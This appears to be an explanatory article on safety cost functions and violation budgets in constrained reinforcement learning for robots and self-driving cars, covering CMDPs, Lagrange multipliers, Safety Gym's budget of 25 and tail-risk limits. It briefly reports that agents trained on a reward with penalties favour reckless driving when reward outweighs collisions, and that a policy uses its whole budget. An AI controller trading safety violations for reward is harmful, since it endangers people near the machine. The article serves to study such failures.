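# Choosing cost functions and violation budgets for safe robot control and autonomous driving

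## What a cost function and a violation budget are

In robotics and autonomous driving, a cost function assigns each step of a machine's operation a number for how far that step breaks a safety requirement. A violation budget is the most cost the designer will accept, expressed as a total, an average or a probability. Engineers use the two together mostly in reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error, often in simulation before it runs on real hardware. Together they define what "safe" means for the finished machine, so a controller can meet its specification and still do harm if the cost function leaves out a hazard or the budget is large.

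A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does. The policy acts in steps, typically many per second, and an episode is one complete run, such as 1,000 steps of driving. At each step the robot receives two separate numbers, a reward for progress on its task and a cost for breaking a safety requirement. A violation is a step or event that the designer has declared unacceptable, such as a collision or a joint torque above its limit.

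### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model that combines these parts is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions and a limit for each. For a single cost, the problem is to choose the policy that will

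maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where r is the reward at each step, c is the cost, d is the budget, and E is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce. A policy that meets the limit is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. With several cost functions, each has its own d and the policy must meet all of them.

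*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed this model as the standard way to state safety requirements for learning agents, and released a set of simulated tasks called Safety Gym. The formula has changed little since. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) starts from the same formula and addresses how to estimate the cost when thousands of short simulations run at once.

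### Why designers keep safety out of the reward

The obvious alternative is to subtract a penalty for each violation from the reward and train on the result. Suppose a driving policy earns 10 points for each completed trip and loses 50 for each collision. A change in driving style that completes six more trips but causes one more collision raises the score by 10, so training will favour it. Raising the penalty to 500 doesn't remove the trade-off, since 51 extra trips still outweigh a collision. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the benchmark, gives a similar example in which reckless driving can be more profitable if the pay per trip is high enough. The company reported seeing this kind of behaviour in agents it had trained without constraints.

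*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, a 2019 conference paper by Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, describes the problem geometrically. When the score is a weighted sum of speed and crashes, all combinations of expected speed and expected crashes with the same score lie on a straight line. The manufacturer sets the line's slope by choosing the weights, but cannot control where on the line the best policy falls, and the paper notes that "high rewards can compensate high penalties".

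Penalties are also hard to set in practice. No formula converts "at most this many violations" into the right penalty, so the designer finds out whether the penalty was right only after training. Ray and colleagues note that a penalty that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too severe may leave an agent that has learned nothing. A fixed penalty also gives no assurance about violations during training, even if the final policy is safe. With a constraint, the designer instead states the acceptable outcome, and the algorithm looks for the penalty that achieves it.

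Critics of constrained methods argue that constraints only move the specification problem, because somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake there can be as damaging as a mistake in the reward. Ray and colleagues concede that costs need specifying but conjecture that they carry over between tasks better than rewards do. A cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another. The conjecture seems right for contact with people, but less clearly so for quantities such as clearance or torque, where the acceptable value depends on speed, hardware and setting.

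### Four choices behind one number

A designer has to choose which events incur a cost, how much each one costs, how to add up the costs, and what limit to set. A budget of 25 is meaningless without the first three choices, and changing any of them changes what the budget permits.

The event might be a collision or entry into a pedestrian buffer, the space around a pedestrian that a vehicle should stay out of. A two-metre buffer generates cost well before anyone gets hurt. The margin is the gap between the point where cost starts and the point where harm starts. A policy can use some of its budget without injuring anyone if the margin is wide, but if there is no margin, setting a budget means accepting an injury for every unit used.

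An indicator cost is 1 when a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, while a graded cost grows with the size or severity of the violation. Suppose a car passes 1.9 metres from a pedestrian on one occasion and 0.1 metres on another, both inside the two-metre buffer. The indicator cost is 1 both times, while a graded cost equal to the depth of the intrusion is 0.1 and then 1.9. One drawback of the indicator cost is that it does not fall when a car already inside the buffer gives the pedestrian more room, unless the car leaves the buffer entirely. With the graded cost, many shallow intrusions can add up to the same total as one deep intrusion, so 19 steps at 1.9 metres have the same total cost as one step at 0.1 metres.

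Some requirements suit one form better than the other. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking robots with both. To keep a robot low enough to pass under an overhanging obstacle, they suggest an indicator cost on the height of its centre of mass, because the requirement applies at every step. To reduce slipping, they use the speed of the foot at ground contact as the cost and limit its average. On a slippery surface that speed may never reach zero, so an indicator would count almost every contact as a violation and provide little information.

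A designer can sum costs over an episode, average them per step, or use a discounted sum that gives later steps less weight. The designer also has to decide how to count simultaneous violations. Safety Gym can report either the sum of all costs at a step or a single 1 if any cost is above zero. A robot that knocks two fragile objects at once incurs a cost of 2 under the first rule and 1 under the second, so the same budget is tighter when costs are summed.

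Ray and colleagues deliberately left the cost limit, or violation budget, out of the benchmark's environments because they considered it the human designer's choice. They argued for setting a budget instead of reducing cost indefinitely because a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, beyond which further reductions no longer make the system meaningfully safer. This argument holds only if the designer sets the budget at that point. If the budget is higher, for instance because training fails with a lower one, the policy meets it while a real risk remains.

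Finally, a budget needs a period in which it applies. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) divides algorithms into those designed to meet the limit only once training has finished and those designed to meet it during training as well. The distinction matters much more for a robot that learns on a factory floor than for one that learns in simulation, where falls hurt nobody.

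### The main kinds of limit

Wachi and colleagues describe seven ways of writing a safety constraint. For most purposes, these seven and limits on tail risk reduce to four kinds.

- An expected total: the average cost per episode must not exceed d. This is the CMDP formula above.
- A per-step probability: the chance that a step is a violation must not exceed D, a number between 0 and 1.
- A limit on tail risk: the average cost of the worst small share of episodes must not exceed d. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR.
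- A cap in every run: the cost of each episode must stay at or below d with probability 1.

A related form, the chance constraint, limits the probability that an episode contains any violation. These limits can differ widely.

Suppose a car runs episodes of 1,000 steps and incurs an indicator cost of 1 for each step it spends inside a pedestrian buffer. Policy A spends 10 steps of every episode inside a buffer. Policy B never enters one in 99 out of 100 episodes, but spends all 1,000 steps of the remaining episode inside one. The budget is an expected total cost of 25 per episode, a figure popularized by Safety Gym.

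| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 10 | 10 |
| Share of all steps inside a buffer | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of any intrusion in an episode | 100% | 1% |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of episodes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Highest cost in a single episode | 10 | 1,000 |

Both policies are well under the budget of 25, and their expected totals give no reason to prefer either. The share of steps with a violation adds no information, because with an indicator cost the expected total is the episode length multiplied by the average per-step probability of a violation. A budget of 25 over 1,000 steps is therefore the same requirement as an average per-step limit of 0.025.

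The other measures separate the policies, but they give opposite results. Policy A fails a 5% chance constraint and B meets it. A meets both a cap of 25 in every run and a CVaR limit of 25 on the worst 1% of episodes, and B fails both. Which policy is safer depends on the harm. If the harm is only that a brief intrusion startles a pedestrian, A is worse because it startles someone on every drive and B very rarely does. If a long intrusion means that the car has lost track of a person in front of it, B's fault is far worse. The designer has to decide which of these matters before choosing the form of the limit, because no expected-total budget can express that preference.

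Oh, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a robotics lecture at Seoul National University, makes the same point with two cost distributions that share an average but differ in how often they reach the failure region. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, accordingly write the CMDP limit in a general form, F(Z) ≤ d, where Z is the total cost of an episode and F is whatever safety measure the designer picks. If F is the average, the result is the ordinary CMDP. Their own choice adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average:

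F(Z) = E[Z] + (φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α) · Std[Z]

Here α is the share of worst outcomes under consideration, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula equals the CVaR when costs are normally distributed, but policy B's costs are not. Their standard deviation is about 99.5, so at α = 0.01 the formula gives roughly 275, far below the true CVaR of 1,000. The measure would still reject policy B, because 275 is far above the budget of 25.

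A limit on the expected number of violations also limits the probability of at least one violation, because that probability can never exceed the expected number. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a chance constraint, which is hard to handle directly, with a limit on the expected total. Meeting the new limit guarantees that the original is met, but the new limit can be much stricter than necessary. To keep the chance of any intrusion at or below 1%, the designer would limit the expected number of intrusion steps to 0.01 per episode. Policy B meets the 1% target exactly, but its expected number is 10, a thousand times that limit.

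Meeting an expected-total or chance constraint does not guarantee meeting a cap on the running total of cost that must hold at every moment of every run. McMahan and Zhu (2024) studied such caps in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their motivating example is a car, which stops when its tank is empty even if its expected fuel use was within the tank's capacity. They proved that policies that are optimal under an expected-total or chance constraint can exceed the cap by an arbitrary amount. Using a smaller expected budget does not reliably fix this, because the resulting policy may earn arbitrarily less reward than the best one that respects the cap. To do well under the cap, a policy generally has to account for the cost so far, so methods that enforce one track the remaining budget as the robot acts. Finding the best policy is also NP-hard (no known method solves every instance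 efficiently), even with one state and two actions.

Most of these differences disappear when the budget is zero. A cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero in practically every run. An expected total of zero, a zero chance of any violation and a cap of zero therefore all require a zero-violation policy, one that never commits the violation. In their work on walking robots, Kim and colleagues found a per-step limit of exactly zero hard to satisfy when the simulation and the policy both contain randomness, and used small positive values instead.

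Wachi and colleagues observe that constraints that must hold with probability 1 usually provide more safety but lower task performance than constraints on averages. In their view, the choice depends on how much safety the application needs.

### The Lagrange multiplier as a price

Most of the widely used algorithms work with an expected total, and many of them enforce it with a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. Let J_r be the expected total reward of a policy and J_c its expected total cost. The algorithm then looks for the policy that maximises

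J_r − λ (J_c − d)

while it adjusts λ, which can never fall below zero. The multiplier is a price per unit of cost. When the policy's cost exceeds the budget the algorithm raises the price, and when the cost is under budget it lowers the price. Suppose λ is 0.5, the budget is 25 and the current policy averages 40 unsafe steps. With a step size of 0.01, the update adds 0.01 × (40 − 25) = 0.15, and λ becomes 0.65. If the policy later averages 15, each update takes 0.1 off the price. In the example of trips and collisions, OpenAI describes this as choosing an acceptable collision rate at the start and then adjusting the fine until the car meets it.

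At any fixed λ, the expression is a weighted sum of reward and cost, which constrained methods were meant to replace. The designer gains control over the outcome because the budget now determines the weight. But the algorithm still accepts violations that increase reward enough, as long as the average cost stays within the budget.

Lagrange multipliers that are adjusted during training can also overshoot, and Oh's lecture lists oscillating multipliers as a cause of unstable training. One alternative is a barrier method, which Kim and colleagues used for their walking robots. It adds a term proportional to log(d − J_c) to the objective. The term falls steeply as the cost J_c approaches the budget d, which favours policies whose cost stays slightly below the budget.

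### Why a budget becomes a target

A budget binds when the policy that would earn the most reward without any limit costs more than the budget allows. If a binding budget limits the expected total cost, the best policy uses all of it. Suppose the budget is 25 unsafe steps, a careful policy averages 15, and a faster policy averages 60 and earns more reward. Using the faster policy for a randomly chosen 22% of episodes and the careful one for the rest would give an average cost of about 15 + 0.22 × 45, or 25, and a higher average reward than the careful policy alone, so the careful policy cannot be the best one within the budget. The same reasoning applies to any policy that costs less than the budget, as long as a more rewarding one exists at higher cost.

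Carrara and colleagues' algorithm does this mixing each time it chooses an action. It picks at random between two actions, one with an expected cost below the budget and one with an expected cost above it, using probabilities that make the overall expected cost equal to the budget. Any other combination would give less expected reward.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports results consistent with this argument, from a test with a cost threshold of 20 on six simulated tasks. The reference method, which combines a common learning algorithm called PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, finished with costs between 18.5 and 20.8, although the tasks ranged from a running humanoid to a robot pressing buttons. Costs landed on both sides of the threshold, as one would expect of a target. Algorithms do not always reach the threshold, however. RLSF, another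 method in the comparison, finished with costs between 3.4 and 17.3 and earned less reward than the reference method on every task.

The rule has two exceptions. First, if the most rewarding policy already costs less than the budget, the budget has no effect and the multiplier falls to zero. Second, if the cap must hold in every run, mixing policies does not help, because each policy in the mixture must respect the cap by itself. Some of the budget may then go unused because every policy with a higher reward would exceed the cap.

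A binding expected-total budget works as a forecast of how often violations will occur, not as a reserve for emergencies. A team that sets the budget at 25 while hoping for 5 should expect something near 25. According to the 2026 comparison, researchers typically set thresholds task by task, in proportion to difficulty, so that results stay informative. Under the comparison's uniform threshold of 20, returns on two of the six tasks fell to near zero for every method. Setting thresholds by difficulty is a sound way to compare algorithms, but the resulting numbers have no particular connection to how much harm anyone would tolerate.

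### Discounted and undiscounted budgets

Many algorithms do not add up costs equally. They multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, so that later steps count for less. This changes the scale of the budget. If a violation has the same probability D at every step, the discounted total is D(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals D/(1 − γ). A per-step limit therefore converts to a discounted limit as

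d = D/(1 − γ)

With D = 0.025 and γ = 0.99, d is 0.025/0.01 = 2.5. Kim and colleagues apply this conversion to both their indicator and their graded costs. For episodes of finite length N, *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives the corrected limit as d = D(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the correction is negligible at 1,000 steps but lowers the limit from 2.5 to about 1.6 at 100 steps.

Mixing the two scales can make the limit far too loose or far too strict. An average per-step limit of 0.025 corresponds to 25 as a plain sum over 1,000 steps and to 2.5 as a discounted sum with γ = 0.99. An engineer who enters 25 into an algorithm that uses the discounted sum allows a violation rate of 0.25, or about 250 unsafe steps per episode, which is ten times what was intended. Entering 2.5 into an algorithm that uses the plain sum makes the requirement ten times too strict and may stop the robot from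 learning its task. To prevent both errors, Lim and Yoo state that the cost limit and the cost must be on the same scale. They also point out that many safety tasks set the threshold as a plain episode sum even where the theory uses discounted costs.

Even a correct conversion depends on the assumption, stated in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, that violations occur evenly over the episode. Suppose a policy spends 10 consecutive steps inside a pedestrian buffer. If they are the first 10 steps, the discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is about 9.6, and the policy fails a limit of 2.5. If they begin at step 500, the discounted cost is about 0.06, and the policy passes. The pedestrian's exposure is the same in both cases, so a designer who trains on discounted cost has good reason to check the finished policy's undiscounted violation count as well.

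## Safety Gym's budget of 25 unsafe steps, and what a budget of zero does

Safety Gym, the benchmark Ray and colleagues released in 2019, popularized the budget of 25 unsafe steps. In each of its environments, a simulated robot has to finish a task in a cluttered space, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

### Robots, tasks and hazards

The benchmark has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and must coordinate them to move. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk before it can attempt any of the tasks. The tasks are to reach a series of target areas (Goal), press whichever button is highlighted (Button), or push a box into a target area (Push).

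Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot should not enter, though they don't physically block it. Vases, pillars and gremlins are physical objects: vases are small and movable, pillars are rigid obstacles, and gremlins move around quickly. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. The software randomly rearranges the layout before every episode, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising a route.

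Each combination of robot and task has a level 1 version with some unsafe elements and a level 2 version with many more, which makes 18 constrained environments. Some objects can be hit without adding to the cost. These include the vase in the level 1 Goal environment and the pillar in level 1 Push, so a policy could knock over the vase in every episode and still have a cost of zero.

In their experiments, Ray and colleagues gave every unsafe step an indicator cost of 1, whatever the robot touched, so 25 steps just inside the edge of a hazard used as much of the budget as 25 steps in contact with a gremlin.

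### No stated reason for 25

Ray and colleagues used a limit of 25 in all their constrained experiments and gave no reason for it. They call the limit a hyperparameter, a setting the experimenter chooses, and list it with the neural network sizes and batch size. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark doesn't explain the choice either.

The paper doesn't show that 25 is the saturation point its argument for budgets relies on, and it is hard to see how it could, because entering a circle on a simulated floor causes no injury or repair bill. The most likely explanation is that 25 made the tasks demanding but still learnable. Even so, 25 does not suit every task equally. On the published learning curves, the axis for average cost runs to about 80 for the Point robot's level 1 Goal task and about 300 for the Car robot's Button tasks, so the same limit requires a much larger cut in the Button tasks.

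Ray and colleagues also used the limit, expressed as a rate of 0.025 per step, to judge violations during training. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps, so an agent could commit 250,000 violations while learning and still meet the limit on average. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, so it could commit 2.5 million. Violations are harmless in simulation, but allowing this many makes the limit unusable for a machine that learns among people.

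### What the constrained agents gave up

The experiments compared two ordinary learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with three constrained ones. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable penalty per unit of cost. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from 2017, limits how much the policy can change in one update, as TRPO does, and calculates the penalty from scratch at each update.

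Ray and colleagues reported results relative to unconstrained PPO, averaged over the 18 environments. The excess cost in the table is how far a policy's average cost exceeds 25, divided by the same figure for PPO.

| Agent | Reward | Excess cost over 25 | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO (no constraint) | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
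| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

If unconstrained PPO averaged 125 unsafe steps in some environment, it would exceed the budget of 25 by 100. A normalized excess of 0.026 would then mean an average of about 28 unsafe steps, and CPO's 0.593 would mean about 84. The two Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost at least two-thirds of the reward, while CPO kept most of the reward but exceeded the limit by a wide margin.

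The loss of reward grew with the density of hazards. PPO-Lagrangian earned 35% of PPO's reward in the level 1 environments and 13% in level 2. With Doggo it earned nothing, though its excess cost was only 0.021. That result shows a weakness in ranking agents by whether they meet the limit. Under one of the paper's comparison rules, any agent that breaks the limit is worse than any agent that meets it, so a robot that averages 24 unsafe steps and never reaches a goal ranks above one that averages 26 and completes the task.

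CPO's failure surprised its testers, because the original experiments had found that it enforced constraints better than Lagrangian methods. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in the algorithm and concluded that their environments were harder than the earlier ones. They had also left out the original's learned predictor, which added cost when a violation was likely to follow. Adding cost before a violation mattered a great deal in later attempts to reach zero violations. The comparison is also limited by its use of three training runs per environment and hand-tuned settings.

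### How later benchmarks used the convention

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark on current simulation software. They kept the three robots and the original tasks and hazards, added a racing car and a four-legged "ant", and introduced tasks with several agents or camera images as input. They then tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments. As in Safety Gym, the experimenter sets the limit.

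However, the limit's unit now varies between tasks. In the new velocity tasks, Ji and colleagues describe the cost as the magnitude of the robot's velocity, so a total of 25 does not mean 25 steps inside a hazard. Their formal definition also discounts later costs, whereas Safety Gym's experiments summed costs without discounting.

*CRAX* (2026), a newer and faster benchmark, deliberately mixes the two kinds of cost. Hitting a solid obstacle or exceeding a speed limit costs 1, while the cost of entering a hazard region can grow with depth, and the cost of rising above a height limit grows with the excess. The paper presents its adjustable cost limit as a way to make tasks harder or easier. That is reasonable in research, but it means that an engineer who copies a cost limit from this literature into a real machine is usually copying a value that reflects how difficult an experiment was.

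### Why a limit of zero does not produce zero violations

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tested a limit of zero in Safety Gym with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. Both algorithms' average cost per episode remained slightly above zero, even after training had converged. When the limit was 0.5, the average cost fell to 0.5.

The multiplier is part of the explanation. After each batch of episodes, it changes in proportion to J_c − d, the average cost minus the limit. With a limit of 0.5, some batches fall below the limit and lower the multiplier while others raise it, so random variation can average out and the policy can settle where the two balance. With a limit of zero and a cost that is never negative, J_c − d is never negative either, so the multiplier never falls and random increases are never reversed.

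With a budget of zero, the penalty weight keeps rising as long as violations occur, but it rises more slowly as they become rarer, so it may not eliminate them. With a step size of 0.01 and an average cost of 0.5, each update adds 0.005 to the weight, and 300 updates add only 1.5.

The cost is zero everywhere outside the hazard, so a robot one centimetre from the edge is penalised no more than one across the room. The algorithm estimates future cost from the violations it has seen, which gives some warning, but the estimate fades as violations disappear from the data. In a batch with no violations, even a very large penalty weight multiplies a cost of zero. The reward then decides the update and pulls the robot back towards the shortest route, which may pass close to a hazard. Ray and colleagues had noted the related limitation that algorithms that don't store past experience must keep having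 unsafe events to learn about them. Both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are of this type.

He et al. attribute the failure to indicator costs, but the appendix to their paper defines the hazard cost as the depth of intrusion, max(0, R − x), where R is the hazard's radius and x is the robot's distance from its centre. Only the pillar cost is an indicator. The argument about missing warnings still holds, because both costs are zero until the violation begins. However, an average hazard cost of 0.5 is a total depth rather than a count of unsafe steps, and could come from many shallow steps or a few deep ones.

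### Negative limits and denser costs

The simplest remedy is to set the limit below zero. When costs are never negative, no policy can meet such a limit, so the algorithm keeps trying to reduce cost. In experiments by He and colleagues, CPO came close to zero violations with a limit of −0.1 and reached zero with −1.0, but lost a lot of reward. When CPO cannot meet its limit, it ignores the reward and makes updates that only reduce cost, so with a negative limit all its updates are of this kind.

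For PPO-Lagrangian, negative limits gave about the same result as a limit of zero. A limit of −1.0 makes the Lagrange multiplier rise faster, but the reward still counts in every update and the cost is still zero until the robot enters the hazard. Tightening a budget can therefore have different effects depending on how the algorithm enforces it.

The next remedy changes the cost function. Let x_t be the distance from the robot to the nearest hazard at step t. He and colleagues charged the robot for every step that brought it closer:

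c_t = max(x_{t−1} − x_t, 0)

CPO quickly reached zero violations under this cost but performed its task badly. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero and kept a satisfactory reward. The cost is very strict because it penalizes any movement toward a hazard, even from the far side of the room. A robot that has to reach a goal near a hazard cannot avoid incurring it.

One of two sensible-looking variants of the cost removed the floor at zero, so moving away from a hazard cancelled the cost of approaching it. Neither algorithm reached zero violations, because when the changes in distance are added up over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel. The total is x_0 − x_T, the starting distance to the nearest hazard minus the final distance. A robot could therefore drive through a hazard and still finish with a negative total if it ended up further from the nearest hazard than it began.

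The other variant assigned a flat cost of 1 to each approaching step. CPO reached zero violations and PPO-Lagrangian nearly did, but the reward collapsed for both. As written in the paper, the formula also assigns a cost of 1 when the distance doesn't change, so a robot that stands still incurs that cost on every step. The cost is the same whether the robot moves slightly or much closer, so it gives the robot no incentive to approach carefully.

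### A searched cost function

He and colleagues then used a computer to search for the cost function. They kept the original cost and added a second, which a very small neural network calculated from the robot's eight readings of hazards or pillars around it. With four hidden units, the network has 8 × 4 + 4 numbers in its first layer and 4 + 1 in its second, 41 in all.

The search began with 50 random networks and trained one CPO agent and one PPO-Lagrangian agent with each. It then ranked the networks by the average of the two agents' original costs and kept the best 10%. If more than 10% had reached zero violations, it selected among those by reward. It then made random changes to the selected networks to produce the next 50 candidates. The whole search took 54 hours on the group's hardware, compared with about four hours for an ordinary training run.

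The resulting function penalizes the robot for being close to a hazard, before it enters. This is in effect a margin, and He and colleagues compared it with margins set by hand. Tripling the size of the penalized area also produced zero violations, but with much less reward. When they removed the original cost and trained only on the searched one, violations fell well below the usual level but not to zero, so the searched function could not replace the original definition of a violation.

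With a limit of zero, the searched cost function creates a constraint that no policy can meet, as a negative limit does. The network's output passes through a sigmoid, whose value is always strictly between 0 and 1, so the combined cost is positive at every step. He and colleagues observed that neither algorithm brought the combined cost down to zero, although the original cost fell quickly. Because the constraint stayed violated throughout, training kept pushing the policy to reduce cost, and the graded cost near hazards provided a direction for doing so. A negative limit keeps up the pressure but doesn't provide that direction, which probably explains why it helped PPO-Lagrangian less.

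The search used one environment, in which the Point robot drives to goals among hazards. The function also worked with pillars and with pushing a box. Both algorithms reached zero violations in all three new combinations of task and obstacle, which neither had done in any of them without the function. Both also reached zero with the Car robot. With Doggo, only PPO-Lagrangian did, because CPO never learned useful behavior with that robot, with or without the added cost. According to the abstract, agents reached zero violations in all environments with performance comparable to the baselines. The results in the body of the paper are more mixed, since CPO did not reach zero with Doggo and the added cost lowered reward.

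### How many clean episodes "zero" requires

The strength of a claim of zero violations depends on how many episodes the researchers observed. He and colleagues do not report a number of evaluation episodes, but they collected 30,000 steps per training iteration and repeated each experiment in five independent training runs, each with its own random seed. Safety Gym's episodes last 1,000 steps, so one iteration contains 30 episodes, or 150 across the five runs.

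If n independent episodes contain no violation, the true share of episodes with a violation could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. For large n this is close to 3/n.

| Episodes without a violation | Highest rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even if the final iteration has no violations in any of the five runs, the policies could therefore still violate the constraint in one episode out of 50. Several clean iterations in a row would strengthen the evidence, but the policy changes between iterations and each run produces a different policy, so the pooled results are weaker evidence about any single policy than they appear in the table. Small violations are also hard to detect because the hazard cost depends on depth. A robot that crosses the edge by a thousandth of a unit for one step adds 0.001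 to the total, which would be invisible on a chart of average cost.

The experiments support the claim that the searched cost made violations rare. To show that a policy violates the constraint in fewer than one episode in 10,000, a team would have to freeze the policy and run about 30,000 episodes without a violation. That is 30 million steps, three times as many as Ray and colleagues used to train the Point robot. Running that many steps is feasible in simulation, and a claim of "zero violation" ought to be based on at least that much testing.

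### One long intrusion or many brief ones

Ray and colleagues justified measuring total cost partly by arguing that equal total costs usually correspond to equal risk. Critics object that this ignores how the violations are distributed over time. A robot that clips the edges of 25 hazards for one step each and a robot that sits inside one hazard for 25 steps both have a cost of 25. If the hazard is a hot surface or a person's path, the second robot is much more dangerous.

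In 2024 researchers proposed a metric that distinguishes the two, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps. It is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode, averaged over episodes. The robot that clips 25 hazards scores 1, and the robot that stays inside one hazard scores 25. They meant it mainly for comparing how safely algorithms explore during training, when long runs are a sign that an agent has not yet learned to leave a hazard.

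Measuring the longest unsafe run can understate violations. A robot that spends 50 steps in a hazard but leaves for a single step in the middle scores about 25 instead of 50, and many separate short violations barely raise the score. When averaged over episodes, the metric can also hide rare disasters, just as total cost does. The car from the earlier example, which stays out of pedestrian buffers in 99 episodes and spends all 1,000 steps of the hundredth inside one, has an average longest run of 10 steps. A car that makes one ten-step intrusion in every episode has the same average. A designer who worries about long intrusions would do better to report the total, the longest run and the worst episodes together.

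### Limits on the tail

Recent algorithms address rare, expensive episodes by limiting tail risk directly. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds the budget:

P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε

Here C is the total cost, ℓ is the budget and ε is the share of episodes that may exceed it. This is a value-at-risk constraint, which limits how often episodes may exceed the budget. CVaR also accounts for how high the cost is in those episodes.

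How often a policy exceeds the budget is hard to estimate when it rarely does so. Suppose ε is 1% and a training batch contains 30 episodes, as in Safety Gym's experiments with the Point robot. If the policy exceeds the budget at exactly the permitted rate, about 74% of batches will contain no such episode for the algorithm to learn from. CVaR is hard to estimate for the same reason, because it also depends on the few worst episodes.

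Tangri and Calliess avoid this by using only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost, which every episode in the batch helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives the largest possible chance of exceeding a value for any distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. Rearranged, their condition is

μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ ℓ

The formula resembles the one Kim, Lee and Oh used, but it does not assume a normal distribution. The car with one disastrous episode in 100 has a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of about 99.5. At ε = 0.01, the left-hand side is 1,000, exactly the cost of the disastrous episode, whereas the formula based on the normal distribution gave about 275.

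This protection leaves much of the budget unused when costs are well behaved. With a budget of 25, a standard deviation of 5 and ε at 5%, the condition allows a mean cost of at most 3.2. If costs were normally distributed, a mean of 16.8 would meet the same 5% limit. The stricter condition's guarantee holds whatever the shape of the distribution, but a designer who adopts it should expect slower or more cautious behaviour.

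Tangri and Calliess found that only their algorithm reliably satisfied the constraint in all three of their benchmark environments. Like CPO's original bound, their theoretical bound on violations during training leaves out errors in estimating costs from a finite number of episodes, and Safety Gym showed that these errors matter for CPO. A tail limit also doesn't solve the problem of a zero budget. If ℓ is zero and costs are never negative, the condition requires both the mean and the standard deviation to be zero, which is equivalent to an ordinary limit of zero.

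### How well current algorithms meet their budgets

An algorithm can still finish training above the limit its designer set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares methods on six tasks with a uniform cost limit of 20. PPO-BT exceeded the limit on all six, with average costs from 20.4 to 28.2. The paper's own method, which has to infer the cost function from people's preferences, had an average cost no more than 0.7 above the limit on any task. PPO-BT's largest overshoot, 41%, came on a task where the robot earned almost no reward, so exceeding the limit did not lead to good performance there.

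*OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, tested how the cost limit affects learning. On a task with four hands and a cost for actuator power, it trained CPO and another constrained algorithm, CUP, with limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. Both finished with average costs above the strictest limit. As expected, CPO played less accurately under the two strict limits than under the two loose ones, but CUP had its lowest average accuracy under the loosest limit. Each setting had only three training runs of 5 million steps, and longer training might change the results, but they suggest that a larger budget does not always improve performance.

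Some researchers respond to these difficulties by relaxing the limit. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that a limit of zero produced very few failures but poorer performance, so its experiments used 0.1 instead. If each failure has a cost of 1, a limit of 0.1 allows an average of one failure in ten episodes. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but someone would have to justify that failure rate for a physical robot.

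Averages at the end of training also don't show how much episodes vary. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, from the documentation for a software library of constrained algorithms, plots the costs of individual episodes for four methods on four tasks. PPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more reward than P3O, a more cautious method, but a larger share of its episodes exceeded the limit. CPO and its variant PCPO differed in the same way. Even these plots understate the worst cases, because OmniSafe removed data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, where a rare long intrusion would appear.

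## Tracking the remaining budget while the robot acts

Individual episodes can run far over a budget partly because an ordinary policy chooses each action from the robot's current position, speed and surroundings, with no record of the cost so far. Suppose a robot has a budget of 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000 and uses all 25 by step 400 because of an awkward layout. For the other 600 steps, it acts as it would if it had used none of the budget. At the average rate of 0.025 violations per step, it adds about 15 more and finishes at about 40. The policy still meets a limit of 25 on the expected total if an equal number of episodes finish at 10.

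### Adding the remaining budget to the state

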